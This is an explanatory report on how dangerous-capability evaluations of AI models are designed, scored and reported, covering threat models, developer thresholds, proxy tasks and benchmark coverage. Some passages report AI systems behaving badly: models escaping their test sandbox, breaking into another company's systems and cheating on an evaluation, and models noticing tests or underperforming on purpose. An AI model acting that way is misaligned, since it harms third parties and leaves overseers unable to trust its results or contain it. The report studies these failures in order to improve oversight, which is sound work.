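# Measurement validity and reporting in dangerous-capability evaluations of AI models

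## What these evaluations measure, and how a score can mislead

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that would enable severe harm, such as helping to make a weapon or breaking into computer networks. Most of the models tested are large language models, which learn from text and code and can now operate software as well as answer questions. AI developers run these evaluations on their own models, usually before release, and publish the results in a system card, the report that accompanies a model. Government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute and independent research groups also run them. The results can matter a lot because many developers have safety policies that call for stronger safeguards when a model reaches a specified level of ability, called a capability threshold.

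Dangerous-capability evaluations focus mostly on three domains. In biology and chemistry, evaluators ask whether a model could help someone produce a pathogen or a toxic agent. In cyber, they ask whether it could find and exploit weaknesses in software, either alone or when used by an attacker. In AI research and autonomy, they ask whether it could do much of the work of building more capable AI, or keep operating outside human control. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), an introduction from a Washington think tank, uses the word "dangerous" only for a capability that weakens a real constraint on a credible route to harm. A model that explains uranium enrichment perfectly well may not meet this definition, because its user may still have no centrifuges.

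The tests take four forms. Question sets, the cheapest form, have the model answer hundreds of exam-style items, which a program or an expert marks. In agent tasks, the model has to accomplish something, such as breaking into a practice server, using a scaffold, which is software that gives it tools, memory and repeated steps. In expert red-teaming, specialists work with the model in open-ended sessions and then judge how much it really helped them. An uplift trial is an experiment that compares people who have the model's help with people who don't.

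These forms can give different impressions of the same danger. A 2025 UK AI Security Institute report, cited by CSIS, found that frontier models outperformed expert baselines on a variety of biology and chemistry tests. In one study, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. But a wet-laboratory trial with 153 participants, using models from mid-2025, found no significant effect of AI on completing the multi-stage work.

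### What a model can do and what it tends to do

Other tests measure what a model tends to do, such as whether it flatters, takes risks or breaks rules. Researchers call these tendencies propensities. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) distinguishes what a model can do from what it tends to do, and notes that the EU's AI Code of Practice suggests considering propensities as well as capabilities.

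The difference has a mathematical side, which Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, set out. They treat a capability as a hidden quantity, θ, of which more is always better. A standard formula from educational testing then links it to success on a task of difficulty b:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

When ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is one half. It approaches certainty as ability grows, and the parameter a sets how sharply it rises. Propensities follow a different curve. Someone choosing between gambles can fail through recklessness or excessive caution, so the chance of success rises with risk aversion, peaks over an acceptable band and falls again. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues build this curve by multiplying two curves of the first kind, one for each edge of the band. They tested the approach on six families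 of language models, using prompts to push each towards one extreme or the other, and predicted behaviour better from capability and propensity together than from either alone. The propensities were mild, such as a preference for red over blue, and the tasks were easy by design, so the experiments were quite unlike tests of weapons or hacking capabilities. They do show how a capable model can score low. If an evaluator fits only the first formula, a tendency such as excessive caution will look like low ability (θ).

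A model's propensity to behave well gives little assurance against misuse. A model with no harmful tendencies of its own is still dangerous if it obeys a malicious user, and a user whose request is refused can reword it. Evaluators of dangerous capabilities therefore try to measure what a model can do rather than what it tends to do. Propensity matters more when the feared harm comes from a model acting on its own.

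### Latent ability

A score records what the model did during the test, but the conclusion drawn from it is usually about the model's latent ability, meaning what it could do under suitable conditions. Cognitive scientists have long drawn a similar distinction between competence (what a system knows) and performance (what it does). *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) traces the distinction to the linguist Noam Chomsky and gives the example of a native speaker who accidentally says "swimmed" despite knowing how to conjugate the verb.

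His other examples are more useful to an evaluator. Babies drop their toys as though they knew nothing about gravity. But when psychologists showed infants puppet shows, which required no motor control, the infants stared longer at unsupported objects that floated than at objects resting on a surface. They had the knowledge, but their poor motor control had hidden it. In the case of Nim Chimpsky, removing the obstacle didn't reveal a hidden ability. Chimpanzees don't learn to speak, but perhaps only because of their vocal tract, so researchers raised Nim among humans and taught him American Sign Language. He learned some words and short phrases but never acquired the syntax, which made it much safer to conclude that chimpanzees lack the competence. Evaluators likewise need to remove the obvious obstacles to an AI model's performance and test it again before they conclude that it lacks a capability.

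*What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (Harding and Sharadin, 2024) gives a careful account of the ability behind a model's performance. Harding and Sharadin start from a definition that they think most practitioners hold implicitly: a model can do something if it does it reliably under some set of background conditions, which include the prompt, the text-generation settings and the surrounding software. Requiring reliability rules out lucky guesses, but the definition is still too broad. Under it, a model that has memorised the answers to a test would count as having the ability being tested, and a model instructed to output 57 whatever the question would count as able to add 23 and 34.

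Harding and Sharadin therefore add a condition. A model has the capability if, in some set of background conditions, it reliably succeeds whenever its output is best explained as directed at the task. In their shorthand, the model would succeed if it "tried", a word they use without making any claim about minds. They propose checking whether an output is directed at the task by varying the problem. The answer should change when a detail that matters to the task changes, such as 23 becoming 24, but not when an irrelevant one does, such as the plus sign becoming the word "plus". The evaluator discards outputs that fail this check and measures how reliably the model succeeds on the rest.

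This account has two consequences for dangerous capabilities. First, ruling a capability out is harder than ruling it in. An evaluator can rule it in by finding one set of conditions in which the model succeeds reliably and not by coincidence. Ruling it out requires grounds for a claim about every set of conditions that a relevant actor could arrange, and nobody can test them all. Second, a refusal is not evidence of inability, because a model that declines a question has not attempted it. Refusals are therefore left out of the count, which may leave few attempts to judge by. If a model refuses 95 questions out of 100 and gets the other five right, its perfect record on attempted questions rests on only five answers. Harding and Sharadin themselves advise caution where a model "tries" on only a narrow range of items.

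How reliably a model must succeed to raise concern also depends on the harm. Harding and Sharadin observe that for some harmful abilities, a single situation in which the model succeeds may be enough. An attacker who can easily rerun a model may need only one working exploit in fifty attempts. Harding and Sharadin leave claims about what people can do with a model to other work. Inexperienced programmers might be able to write malware with the help of a model that could not produce it alone, and measuring that requires an uplift trial.

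*Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) defines capability differently, as a consistent pattern of behaviour over groups of similar test items. This definition suits the paper's purpose of choosing training data to fix a model's weaknesses. It is a poor fit for safety, since a model that consistently refused every question about toxins would seem to count as weak in toxicology. The paper also calls a single failed item "an observation rather than a diagnosis", because ambiguous wording, an unstable output or an error in reading the answer can each cause a failure. That caution applies under either definition.

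### Validity

Validity is how well the evidence supports a conclusion drawn from a test score. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) takes this idea from psychological and educational testing, drawing on Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl's 1955 paper and Samuel Messick's work of the 1990s. In this tradition, validity depends on the claim as much as on the test. A system that solves olympiad mathematics problems can probably also solve textbook linear algebra problems, but its score is weak evidence that it reasons like a human expert. The further a claim goes beyond what the test measured, the more evidence it needs. For example, if a model solves 15 of 20 practice hacking challenges, little more evidence is needed to claim that it could solve similar ones, but much more is needed to claim that it could shut down an electricity company.

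Four kinds of validity matter most here. The first is content validity, which is whether the test covers everything relevant. If a set of biology questions covers growing a virus thoroughly but has nothing on working out why an experiment failed, it leaves out a part of the work where novices may well get stuck.

A test has construct validity if it measures all of the intended ability and nothing else. The ability is a construct, meaning that no one can observe it directly; "skill at offensive hacking" is an example. A model may pass a hacking challenge by recalling a solution that is already on the internet. It may also find the flaw but fail over punctuation because the marking program accepts only one answer format.

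A score has criterion validity if it agrees with, or predicts, an outcome that people already trust as a standard. Treating protocol writing as a sign of laboratory success assumes that one predicts the other. The wet-lab result from the virus studies above gives a reason to doubt that assumption but doesn't disprove it, because the two studies differed in more than the outcome they measured and a trial with 153 people can miss a moderate effect.

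External validity concerns whether the result carries over to other settings. An agent that takes over a simulated company network with no one watching may fail against a security team that notices it on the first day. Some of the gap between test and real conditions is permanent because, as CSIS points out, a safe test cannot perfectly reproduce a classified network, an advanced laboratory or a real crisis.

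Salaudeen and colleagues add consequential validity, which covers the effects of using the test. For example, Article 51 of the EU AI Act refers to benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with a fixed scoring rule, as indicators for classifying models by systemic risk. A benchmark that measures the wrong thing can therefore result in legal duties for the wrong developers. Some authors use "construct validity" as the name for the whole subject.

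*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on how well the field's benchmarks measure what they claim to. The review began with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading machine learning and language processing conferences. A keyword search narrowed these to 2,189, and a language model screened those down to 522. Twenty-nine expert reviewers then selected the 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark, and recorded what each paper claimed to measure and which tasks and metric it used.

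Of the 445 papers, 78.2% defined what they measured, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 12.3% took their tasks only from readily available datasets. Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so in most of them a reader could not tell a real difference between two models from noise. Only about half (53.4%) gave any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to measure, and 32.4% compared models with people.

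These figures need some care because reviewers coding the same paper agreed only moderately (a mean kappa of .524 in a sample of 46 papers, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The review also covers conference benchmarks of all sorts, from code generation to reasoning, and dangerous-capability tests may be better or worse. Bean and colleagues found that 61.2% of the benchmarks targeted a composite ability, and they advise measuring the parts separately. This finding is relevant to dangerous-capability tests because helping to build a biological weapon is a highly composite ability.

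### Two ways to be wrong

An evaluation can report a capability as absent when the model has it, or as present when the model lacks it.

An evaluation can miss a dangerous capability because the model refuses the task, the prompts are poor, the tools break or the marking is too strict. It can also miss one because the model detects that it is being tested. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report* that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before deployment. A developer might then release a model without the safeguards it needs. If the developer has published the model's weights (the numbers that make it up), nobody can recall them.

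A false report that a model has a dangerous capability comes from memorised answers, lenient scoring, luck or cheating. It can lead a developer to restrict a model that biologists and security staff could have used well. CSIS argues that cyber-capable models should not be restricted too heavily, because defenders need them before attackers have them. False reports also harm policy. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a brief for policymakers, warns that the gap between narrow tests and sweeping claims already drives misguided regulation and investment. It advises them to ask what someone claims, what they tested, and whether the two match. The brief is concerned with inflated claims about "reasoning", but a warning about bioweapons based on a multiple-choice quiz fails the same check.

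An unnecessary safeguard adds expense and annoyance, while a missing one could contribute to a catastrophe, which is a good argument for tolerating some false alarms. Several companies followed similar reasoning in 2025. According to Bengio and colleagues, they released new models with additional safeguards after tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices in developing biological weapons. The companies made this decision under uncertainty, so it doesn't prove that the models had the capability. Bengio and colleagues also describe an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers, in which early action can entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed.

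Both errors can occur in a single test run. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cyber evaluation had escaped their isolated environment, broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, and obtained information that helped them cheat on the test. An evaluator who looked only at the final score could have credited the models with solving problems they had not solved, and would have missed a far more serious ability. According to OpenAI's preliminary account, the models had exploited a previously unknown vulnerability and moved across another company's systems.

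### From feared harm to published sentence

One feared harm is that a criminal gang without specialist staff could use a model to cripple a hospital's computers. Getting from a fear like this to a developer's published claim involves several decisions, and later ones usually don't correct an early mistake. If the tasks never test an ability, no statistical method can recover it from the results.

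1. The evaluators write a threat model, a described route from an actor to a specific harm: who the gang are, what they already have, and where they would get stuck without the model.
2. They state what the model would have to do for that route to work, and which results would count for and against.
3. They choose tasks. Attacking a real hospital is out of the question, so they use proxy tasks, safe stand-ins such as a simulated network.
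4. They try to bring out the model's full ability with prompts, tools, computing budget and perhaps further training. Whatever they fail to bring out is the elicitation gap.
5. They run the tasks and look into the failures. The model may have refused, hit a broken tool, underperformed deliberately, or simply not known how.
6. They score the runs and check that the successes are genuine.
7. They compare the results with what people can do, both experts and novices, with the model and without it.
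8. They write the conclusion. "The model cannot carry out such an attack", "we found no evidence that it can" and "we cannot rule out that it can" are very different statements, and a developer could publish any of them on the strength of the same two successes in fifty attempts.

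## State what the evaluation has to show

Before choosing tasks, evaluators have to state their concern about a model as a claim that a result could support or contradict. "Is this model dangerous in cyber?" is too vague to test because it doesn't specify the attacker, the target or the amount of help.

### The threat model

*Frontier Capability Assessments*, from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, describes how AI developers usually begin. They choose a broad area of risk, then work with specialists to write detailed threat models, which the Forum calls threat scenarios. The specialists draw on past cases and on their own projections of what models will be able to do. For the hospital attack, a usable scenario specifies the gang's skills and budget, the hospital's defences and the damage that would follow. These details change the test, because a gang that already has one competent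 programmer needs much less help from the model.

Developers also have to decide which scenarios deserve regular testing. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets five conditions:

- There is a plausible causal route to the harm.
- Evaluators can measure abilities that closely track it.
- The harm is severe, which for OpenAI means that it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars.
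- Nobody could have caused it in the same way, at that scale or for that cost, with the tools of about 2021.
- The harm is immediate, or nobody could feasibly remedy it.

OpenAI applies these conditions to three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It puts nuclear and radiological weapons in a secondary "research" category, partly because nobody can fully study their development outside a classified setting. Under the condition about measurement, even a large danger can go without regular testing because it is hard to test. A domain's absence from a system card therefore doesn't show that the model is safe in that domain.

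### The abilities the route depends on

After choosing a scenario, evaluators list its steps and look for the ones where the actor would get stuck without the model. OpenAI's biological tests, for example, follow five stages: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. Evaluators learn little about the danger a model adds by testing it on a step the actor can already manage. A model that is good at guessing passwords doesn't help the gang much if they can buy stolen hospital passwords. But if nobody in the gang knows how to find and disable the backups, help with that step could decide whether the attack works.

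The Frontier Model Forum describes three kinds of assessment, each with its own assumptions. A relative capability assessment compares a new model with one the developer has already judged acceptable. If the new model scores consistently lower on relevant tests, the developer infers that it is no more dangerous. This assumes that the earlier judgement was right and that the tests would reveal any improvement that matters. A model can match its predecessor on general tests and still have improved in one narrow, risky area.

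A bottleneck assessment tests a model on the specific abilities that experts think an actor needs to cause the harm but lacks. If a lack of laboratory skill stops novices, evaluators test whether the model can guide a novice through a laboratory protocol. This method works only if the experts are right about the bottleneck. A threat simulation avoids that assumption by having people work through a large part of the scenario, with and without the model, but it has to be realistic and include enough participants to detect an effect.

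The Forum suggests that developers can start with the simpler assessments and move to the more demanding ones when the simpler ones can't clear a model. This saves effort on models that are well behind the best. But if developers are wrong about the reference model in a relative assessment, the mistake carries over to every model they clear by comparison with it.

### The threshold

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes two capability thresholds. A model at the High level could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and it needs safeguards before release. A model at the Critical level could open unprecedented new routes to severe harm, and it also needs safeguards during development.

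Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, sets four thresholds in version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July 2026. Two of them, CB-1 and CB-2, cover chemical and biological weapons. These two differ from OpenAI's levels in the actor, task and point of comparison they specify.

| Threshold | Who uses the model | What it makes possible | Compared with |
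|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI High | Novices with a basic relevant technical background | Creating known biological or chemical threats | Unlimited use of the tools of 2021 |
| OpenAI Critical | An expert, or nobody | An expert develops a highly dangerous new threat, or the model, connected to equipment, completes the full production cycle of a regulated or new biological threat by itself | No baseline given |
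| Anthropic CB-1 | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | Creating or obtaining, and deploying, weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage | No baseline given |
| Anthropic CB-2 | A well-resourced team, for example with millions of dollars and recent PhDs | Designing and deploying a new weapon from start to finish without one of the few world-leading specialists | A world with only the best AI models of 2023 |

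A threshold's wording can decide whether a model meets it. A model that helps a novice make a known toxin, but can't help spread it, meets OpenAI's High definition as written and falls short of CB-1. The fixed years in the last column keep the baseline from moving. If evaluators instead compared each model with last year's models, every release might add only a little help and none would ever cross the threshold. However, a fixed baseline makes experiments awkward, because the comparison group has to work without tools that everyone now uses.

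The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. A model reaches the first level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if it gives actors with low to medium resources enough help to add expected harm on a severe scale. Because the threshold is defined by expected harm, evaluators also need some estimate of how many people would try to cause such harm and how often they would succeed.

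A model reaches OpenAI's High level for cyber if it removes a bottleneck to attacking at scale. It could do so by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice. A model reaches the Critical level if, without human intervention, it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and build working exploits for them. It also reaches Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from only a general goal. The hospital scenario is closer to High than to Critical. Evaluators have to decide what "many" and "reasonably" mean before they can use either definition. None of Anthropic's four thresholds covers cyberattacks.

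For AI research, a model reaches OpenAI's High level if its effect, compared with how OpenAI's researchers worked in 2024, equals giving each of them a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant. It reaches Critical if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if, for several months, it produces new generations of models in a fifth of the time that equal progress took in 2024. A model reaches Google DeepMind's level for automation, again in the 2025 version, if it can fully do the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at roughly comparable cost.

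Anthropic counts its own threshold as met if models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automated research. Doubling is a steep requirement because progress compounds. If an ordinary year brings three times the computing power and algorithms three times as efficient, the combined gain is 9-fold, and a year at double speed brings a gain of 9 × 9 = 81-fold. Anthropic includes a doubling that it expects as well as one that it has observed, so testing today's model may not be enough to determine whether the threshold is met. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes a November 2026 filing in which Anthropic declared the threshold met based on an expected doubling.

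Anthropic's remaining threshold concerns AI systems that could sabotage the organisations using them. Whether a system meets this threshold depends on how heavily people rely on it, what it can access, and its ability to act independently and covertly. The same model could therefore meet the threshold at one company but not at another.

Evaluators should name the version of the policy they test against, because the definitions change. Anthropic revised its threshold for novel weapons in May 2026, and in August Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting its framework.

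### What a proxy task can prove

Evaluators have to infer from a model's result on a proxy task whether it could do the dangerous task. Failure on the proxy rules the capability out only if the proxy is necessary, meaning that any model able to do the dangerous task could also do the proxy. Success shows that the model has the capability only if the proxy is sufficient, meaning that any model able to do the proxy could also do the dangerous task.

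Suppose the proxy is breaking into a practice server through a known software flaw. The result doesn't show whether a model would help the gang. A model that fails might still help them, since they could get in with a stolen password, and one that succeeds might be useless to them because the practice server has no security staff or backups.

The ability to move from one infected machine to the rest of the network looks like a better proxy for ruling the capability out, since shutting down a whole hospital seems to require it. But a security specialist might object that the gang could skip this step by taking over the central administration server directly. Evaluators need to hear such objections before the test, while they can still change the task.

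When a route has several necessary steps, a solid failure on one of them is enough to block it, provided the actor can't get past that step by other means. Success on each step separately is weaker evidence than it appears, because the model or its user still has to join the steps together. Easy tasks therefore tend to be better for ruling a capability out, and hard tasks for ruling it in.

Few proxies are necessary or sufficient, so evaluators ask how often dangerous models would pass the proxy (the detection rate) and how often harmless ones would (the false alarm rate).

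### The assumptions behind a negative result

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) lists the assumptions a developer makes when it treats poor performance on proxy tasks as evidence of safety. Barnett and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, want regulators to make developers publish these assumptions and defend them before outside experts. Their paper is an argument and reports no experiments.

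For models that already exist, they name three assumptions: that the evaluators have considered every relevant route to harm; that the proxy tasks are valid, meaning a model that fails them can't do the dangerous task; and that the evaluators have brought out the model's full abilities.

Barnett and Thiergart think developers might be able to justify all three for misuse by people. Evaluators would need to understand the routes as well as the attackers do, which is hard when the attacker is a state. But evaluators can gain an advantage over attackers by testing versions without safety training and by training the model further, while the public gets only monitored access.

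That advantage can disappear. If the developer publishes the model's weights, or someone steals them, attackers can do the same further training with no time limit. Better scaffolds also appear after the test. OpenAI therefore treats a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what people may later get from the model. Because a justified assumption about misuse may stop being justified, evaluators need to say what would make them test again.

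Barnett and Thiergart are much more doubtful about models acting on their own. Such a model might notice routes that no human has thought of, or carry out a familiar plan in an inhuman way, without using the skill the proxy task tests. Evaluators also have no human attacker whose ability they could aim to match, so they would have to get close to the model's true limit, and the model might deliberately underperform. The Hugging Face break-in gives their doubts some support, since the models got help with the test by a route its designers had not closed off.

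The doubt applies most strongly to proxies tied to one particular plan. Some abilities seem necessary for almost any plan, and evaluators can test for those without guessing which plan a model would use. For example, a model that loses track of its work after ten minutes can't run a sabotage campaign lasting months. But this reasoning works only for weak models. Once a model can work steadily for long periods, the general proxies no longer rule anything out, and Barnett and Thiergart's objection applies fully to the specific ones.

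Anthropic similarly concedes in its policy that a case against sabotage may at first rely heavily on what models can't do, but will probably need monitoring, restricted access and evidence about the models' tendencies as the risk becomes harder to rule out. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes its case on misaligned models in eight numbered claims, one of which is that its threat modelling is sufficient. This claim is close to the declaration Barnett and Thiergart asked for. Stating it doesn't show that it is justified, and one of the limitations the report lists is that models might have stronger covert abilities than Anthropic believes.

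Barnett and Thiergart's remedy is more contentious than their list of assumptions. They say development of high-risk systems should stop unless the assumptions hold with very high probability. They also say nobody can currently justify several of them, so a regulator who applied this rule strictly would have to halt that work whatever the test scores were. Someone who thinks this goes too far can still require the list. Barnett and Thiergart think evaluations are worth running without full justification, as long as nobody uses them to argue that a system is safe.

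### Safety buffers

If evaluators wait until a model crosses a threshold, the safeguards may arrive too late. A safety buffer is a gap between the result that triggers action and the threshold. It allows for ability gained before the next test and ability that the current test missed.

Anthropic's earlier policy included a buffer: a warning test was meant to trigger while a model was still about a sixfold increase in training scale short of the dangerous level. If evaluators test at every fourfold increase, a model just below the warning level at one test will be at most four times that scale at the next, which leaves a factor of 1.5 before the dangerous level. If they test only at every eightfold increase, the model could cross the dangerous level between tests.

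The arithmetic works only if evaluators know how ability grows with scale. In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that it had not explicitly designed its tests in one domain to establish the buffer. It could not predict the gap with confidence using its techniques, so it had relied on observation and rough predictions (Anthropic 2026, log of policy updates). It judged the risk minimal because abilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale.

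A buffer also needs something to measure at the warning stage. Evaluators look for precursor abilities, which they expect to appear before the dangerous one. Barnett and Thiergart list seven assumptions behind this approach:

1. Evaluators have covered the threats relevant to the next models.
2. Their proxy tasks measure the precursors properly.
3. The dangerous ability can't develop without the precursors.
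4. Evaluators have brought out the precursors fully.
5. The gap in computing power between precursor and danger is wide enough to act in.
6. Evaluators are tracking everything that raises ability, including data and algorithms as well as computing power.
7. Their forecasts are accurate.

The third and fifth assumptions matter most for the buffer. Barnett and Thiergart accept that a model will probably learn basic programming before it can write complicated code with a hidden back door, but they point out that a precursor and a dangerous ability may arrive together if both come from a third factor. In that case, a buffer of any nominal size provides no safety margin. They are more hopeful about the sixth assumption, since developers know what goes into their models and a law could require them to report it.

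Developers can also use an earlier threshold as a buffer. OpenAI's High level for AI self-improvement partly works this way, because OpenAI wants to have made significant progress on security and safety research by the time a model reaches High, before one reaches Critical. OpenAI also says it will begin work on safeguards when a model looks likely to cross a threshold, without waiting for a formal decision. This kind of buffer can work with an inexact forecast, as long as someone acts on it despite the uncertainty.

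### The decision rule

Before running the test, evaluators should write down which results would show that the model has the capability, which would show that it doesn't, and which would be inconclusive. Otherwise, people can choose a standard to fit the score after they have seen it.

OpenAI does part of this with "indicative thresholds", which are scores on automated tests, set in advance, that indicate a model may have reached a capability threshold. An internal Safety Advisory Group then reviews all the evidence. It can decide whether the model has crossed the threshold or ask for deeper work, such as expert red-teaming or a laboratory study. Anthropic says AI is developing too fast for it to specify in much detail which evaluations will be decisive, and asks for a reasoned case instead. This approach has some merit, because fixing the pass mark doesn't fix a bad test. But a developer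 can keep its policy flexible and still set the rule for each test it runs in advance.

For the hospital scenario, the evaluators might conclude that the model has the capability if it repeatedly shuts down the records system on realistic, defended networks while following instructions that an untrained person could write. They would conclude that it lacks the capability if it never gets beyond the first machine, even with the best available tools, and security specialists have agreed beforehand that every route in the scenario requires getting beyond that machine. They would treat any other result as inconclusive.

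The open category needs its own consequence, such as extra safeguards while testing continues. In August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in its Astra model. After further tests, it announced in *Path to Astra* on 1 September that the model met the threshold.

### What a negative result is worth

Suppose evaluators think, before testing, that a model has a 20% chance of being over the threshold. Their test never gives a false alarm, and it detects 60% of models that are over the threshold. The model tests negative.

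Imagine 1,000 models in this position. Of these, 200 are over the threshold, and the test detects 120 and misses 80. The other 800 are under it and all test negative. That makes 880 negative results, 80 of them wrong, so the chance that a model with a negative result is over the threshold is 80/880, or 9.1%. If the test detects 95%, it misses only 10 models, and the chance falls to 10/810, or 1.2%. With p for the prior probability and d for the detection rate, the formula is:

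P(over threshold | negative) = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]

A negative result on the weaker test cuts the risk by only about half. To get below 1% from the same starting point, the detection rate would have to be about 96%. The result also depends on the prior. Starting from 50%, a negative on the weaker test leaves a 28.6% chance that the model is over the threshold. False alarms make little difference to a negative result, since a 10% false alarm rate would raise the 9.1% only to 10%. They matter much more for a positive result, which at that rate would mean a 60% chance that the model is over the threshold instead of certainty.

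A second test helps only if it can catch dangerous models that the first one missed. If two tests each detect 60% of dangerous models and their misses are independent, a second negative lowers the chance that the model is dangerous from 9.1% to 3.8%. If both tests use the same poor scaffold and miss the same models, the chance stays at 9.1%.

The detection rate is rarely known. To measure it, evaluators would need models known from another source to be over the threshold, so they could count how many the test found. Few such models exist. Confirming one directly would mean letting it contribute to the harm, and the best safe substitute, a large trial with human participants, is slow and can miss an effect. Models that developers have declared over a threshold don't solve the problem, because the declaration is often based partly on the same tests.

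Evaluators can train a known ability into a model, hide it and see whether the test finds it, but a planted ability may be easier or harder to find than one that arose in ordinary training. The rate also changes from model to model. A test that worked well on last year's models may do worse on one that detects it is being tested. Evaluators who can't estimate the rate can publish the calculation for several plausible values, along with the prior they used, so readers can see how much the conclusion depends on these assumptions.

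## Choose tasks that cover the capability

A test can detect a dangerous capability only if its tasks require that capability. Coverage is the share of the relevant abilities and conditions that the tasks sample. For the hospital attack, evaluators could draw a grid with a row for each of the five things the gang has to do: get in, move between machines, take over administrator accounts, disable the backups and lock the patient records. Three columns could represent a network with no protection, one with standard security software, and one with staff watching it. If every task involves either getting into an unprotected network or moving between machines inside one, the tasks cover two of the 15 cells, and the scores are direct evidence about those two only.

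Some cells matter more than others. One good task on disabling backups, where the gang would get stuck, is more useful than ten on getting in.

*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) offers practitioners' advice on filling such a grid, with examples from cybersecurity. To test whether a model can find software flaws, Gekker and colleagues recommend varying the type of flaw, the setting of the attack and the programming language, because a model can improve sharply at one kind of problem and not at others. They also recommend that some tasks overlap. A capable model may fail a task because its designers assumed a particular approach, and a weak model may pass by luck, so a second task on the same skill provides a check. They also suggest varying the difficulty, with some tasks easier than the capability threshold, so that evaluators can see a model approaching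 it. They report no experiments and say that testing their guidelines experimentally would be valuable.

They also ask, without answering, how many similar challenges a model has to fail before evaluators can conclude that it can't find flaws of that type. Suppose a model can find 10% of the flaws of a certain type, which may be enough for an attacker with many targets. If evaluators choose five challenges at random, the model will fail all of them 0.9^5 = 59% of the time. Evaluators need at least 29 challenges to bring that below 5%. This assumes that the challenges are a random sample of the flaws an attacker would meet, but designers may have picked the flaws that were easiest to turn into a task.

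Tasks can also test skills outside the capability. Several cyber evaluations have used challenges from CSAW, a public hacking competition. Gekker and colleagues point out that some of these test general computer science, such as searching for a route through a maze. A model that solves more of those challenges may not be any better at hacking.

### What public benchmarks cover

The EU's Code of Practice turns the AI Act's requirements into commitments for developers of the most powerful models. It names 13 capabilities and nine propensities to consider when assessing systemic risk. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) counted how many questions in widely used public benchmarks relate to each.

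Prandi and colleagues reviewed the published documentation of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google, and chose five benchmarks that seemed likely to be relevant to the Code's list. They added a sixth, Humanity's Last Exam, a newer set of expert-written questions, to see whether it did any better. The six benchmarks contain 194,955 questions, 59% of them from MMLU, a collection of academic and professional exams. Experts labelled a sample of 597 questions, and the researchers checked three language models against those labels. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed most closely with the experts (a kappa of 0.75 on capabilities), so they used it to label all the questions.

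| Capability named in the Code | Questions |
|---|---|
| Processing images, sound and other media | 9,502 |
| Long-horizon planning, forecasting or strategising | 851 |
| Manipulating, persuading or deceiving | 642 |
| Controlling physical systems | 277 |
| Using tools, including computers | 191 |
| Learning new tasks adaptively | 169 |
| Offensive cyber | 31 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | 17 |
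| Reasoning about itself | 11 |
| Autonomy | 5 |
| Evading human oversight | 0 |
| Replicating, improving or modifying itself | 0 |
| Automated AI research and development | 0 |

Even the larger counts overstate the coverage. Most of the 9,502 questions about images and other media come from MMLU and contain only text, such as a description of a geometrical diagram. Prandi and colleagues also grouped the capabilities and propensities by the kind of disaster they could lead to, and assigned 844 questions to loss of control over AI. Of these, 813 concern misalignment with human intentions. Most of the 813 are philosophy exam questions about ethical theories, which a model could answer correctly and still evade its overseers.

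The three zeros are less certain than they look. The labelling model classed only 17 of nearly 195,000 questions as concerning chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, so the experts' sample of 597 probably contained none. The kappa therefore gives little evidence of how well the model recognises such questions. Prandi and colleagues argue that the zeros would hold even with considerable labelling error. That seems likely, since people who write benchmarks of common sense, social bias and school knowledge have no reason to include questions about self-replication.

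A more serious limit is the choice of benchmarks. Prandi and colleagues acknowledge that their sample excludes developers' private tests and confidential evaluations by outside groups. Their list of tests in use shows that OpenAI and Anthropic use biology tests from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, but none of these is among their six benchmarks. They also excluded benchmarks of coding accuracy, which are closer to AI research than a general-knowledge exam is. Their statement that no established methods exist for detecting AI research ability goes too far, because RE-Bench, a public set of seven machine-learning research tasks, was already in use. The counts support their narrower conclusion that a developer can't meet the Code with public benchmarks of this kind alone, but they don't show that developers leave the dangerous capabilities untested.

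### Isolated challenges and whole attacks

Evaluators must also decide how many of the steps leading to harm each task should include. In cyber, the usual narrow task is a capture-the-flag challenge, in which the model must break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) runs many of these at several levels of difficulty. It has also built a cyber range called The Last Ones, a simulated company network in which a model must complete a 32-step attack.

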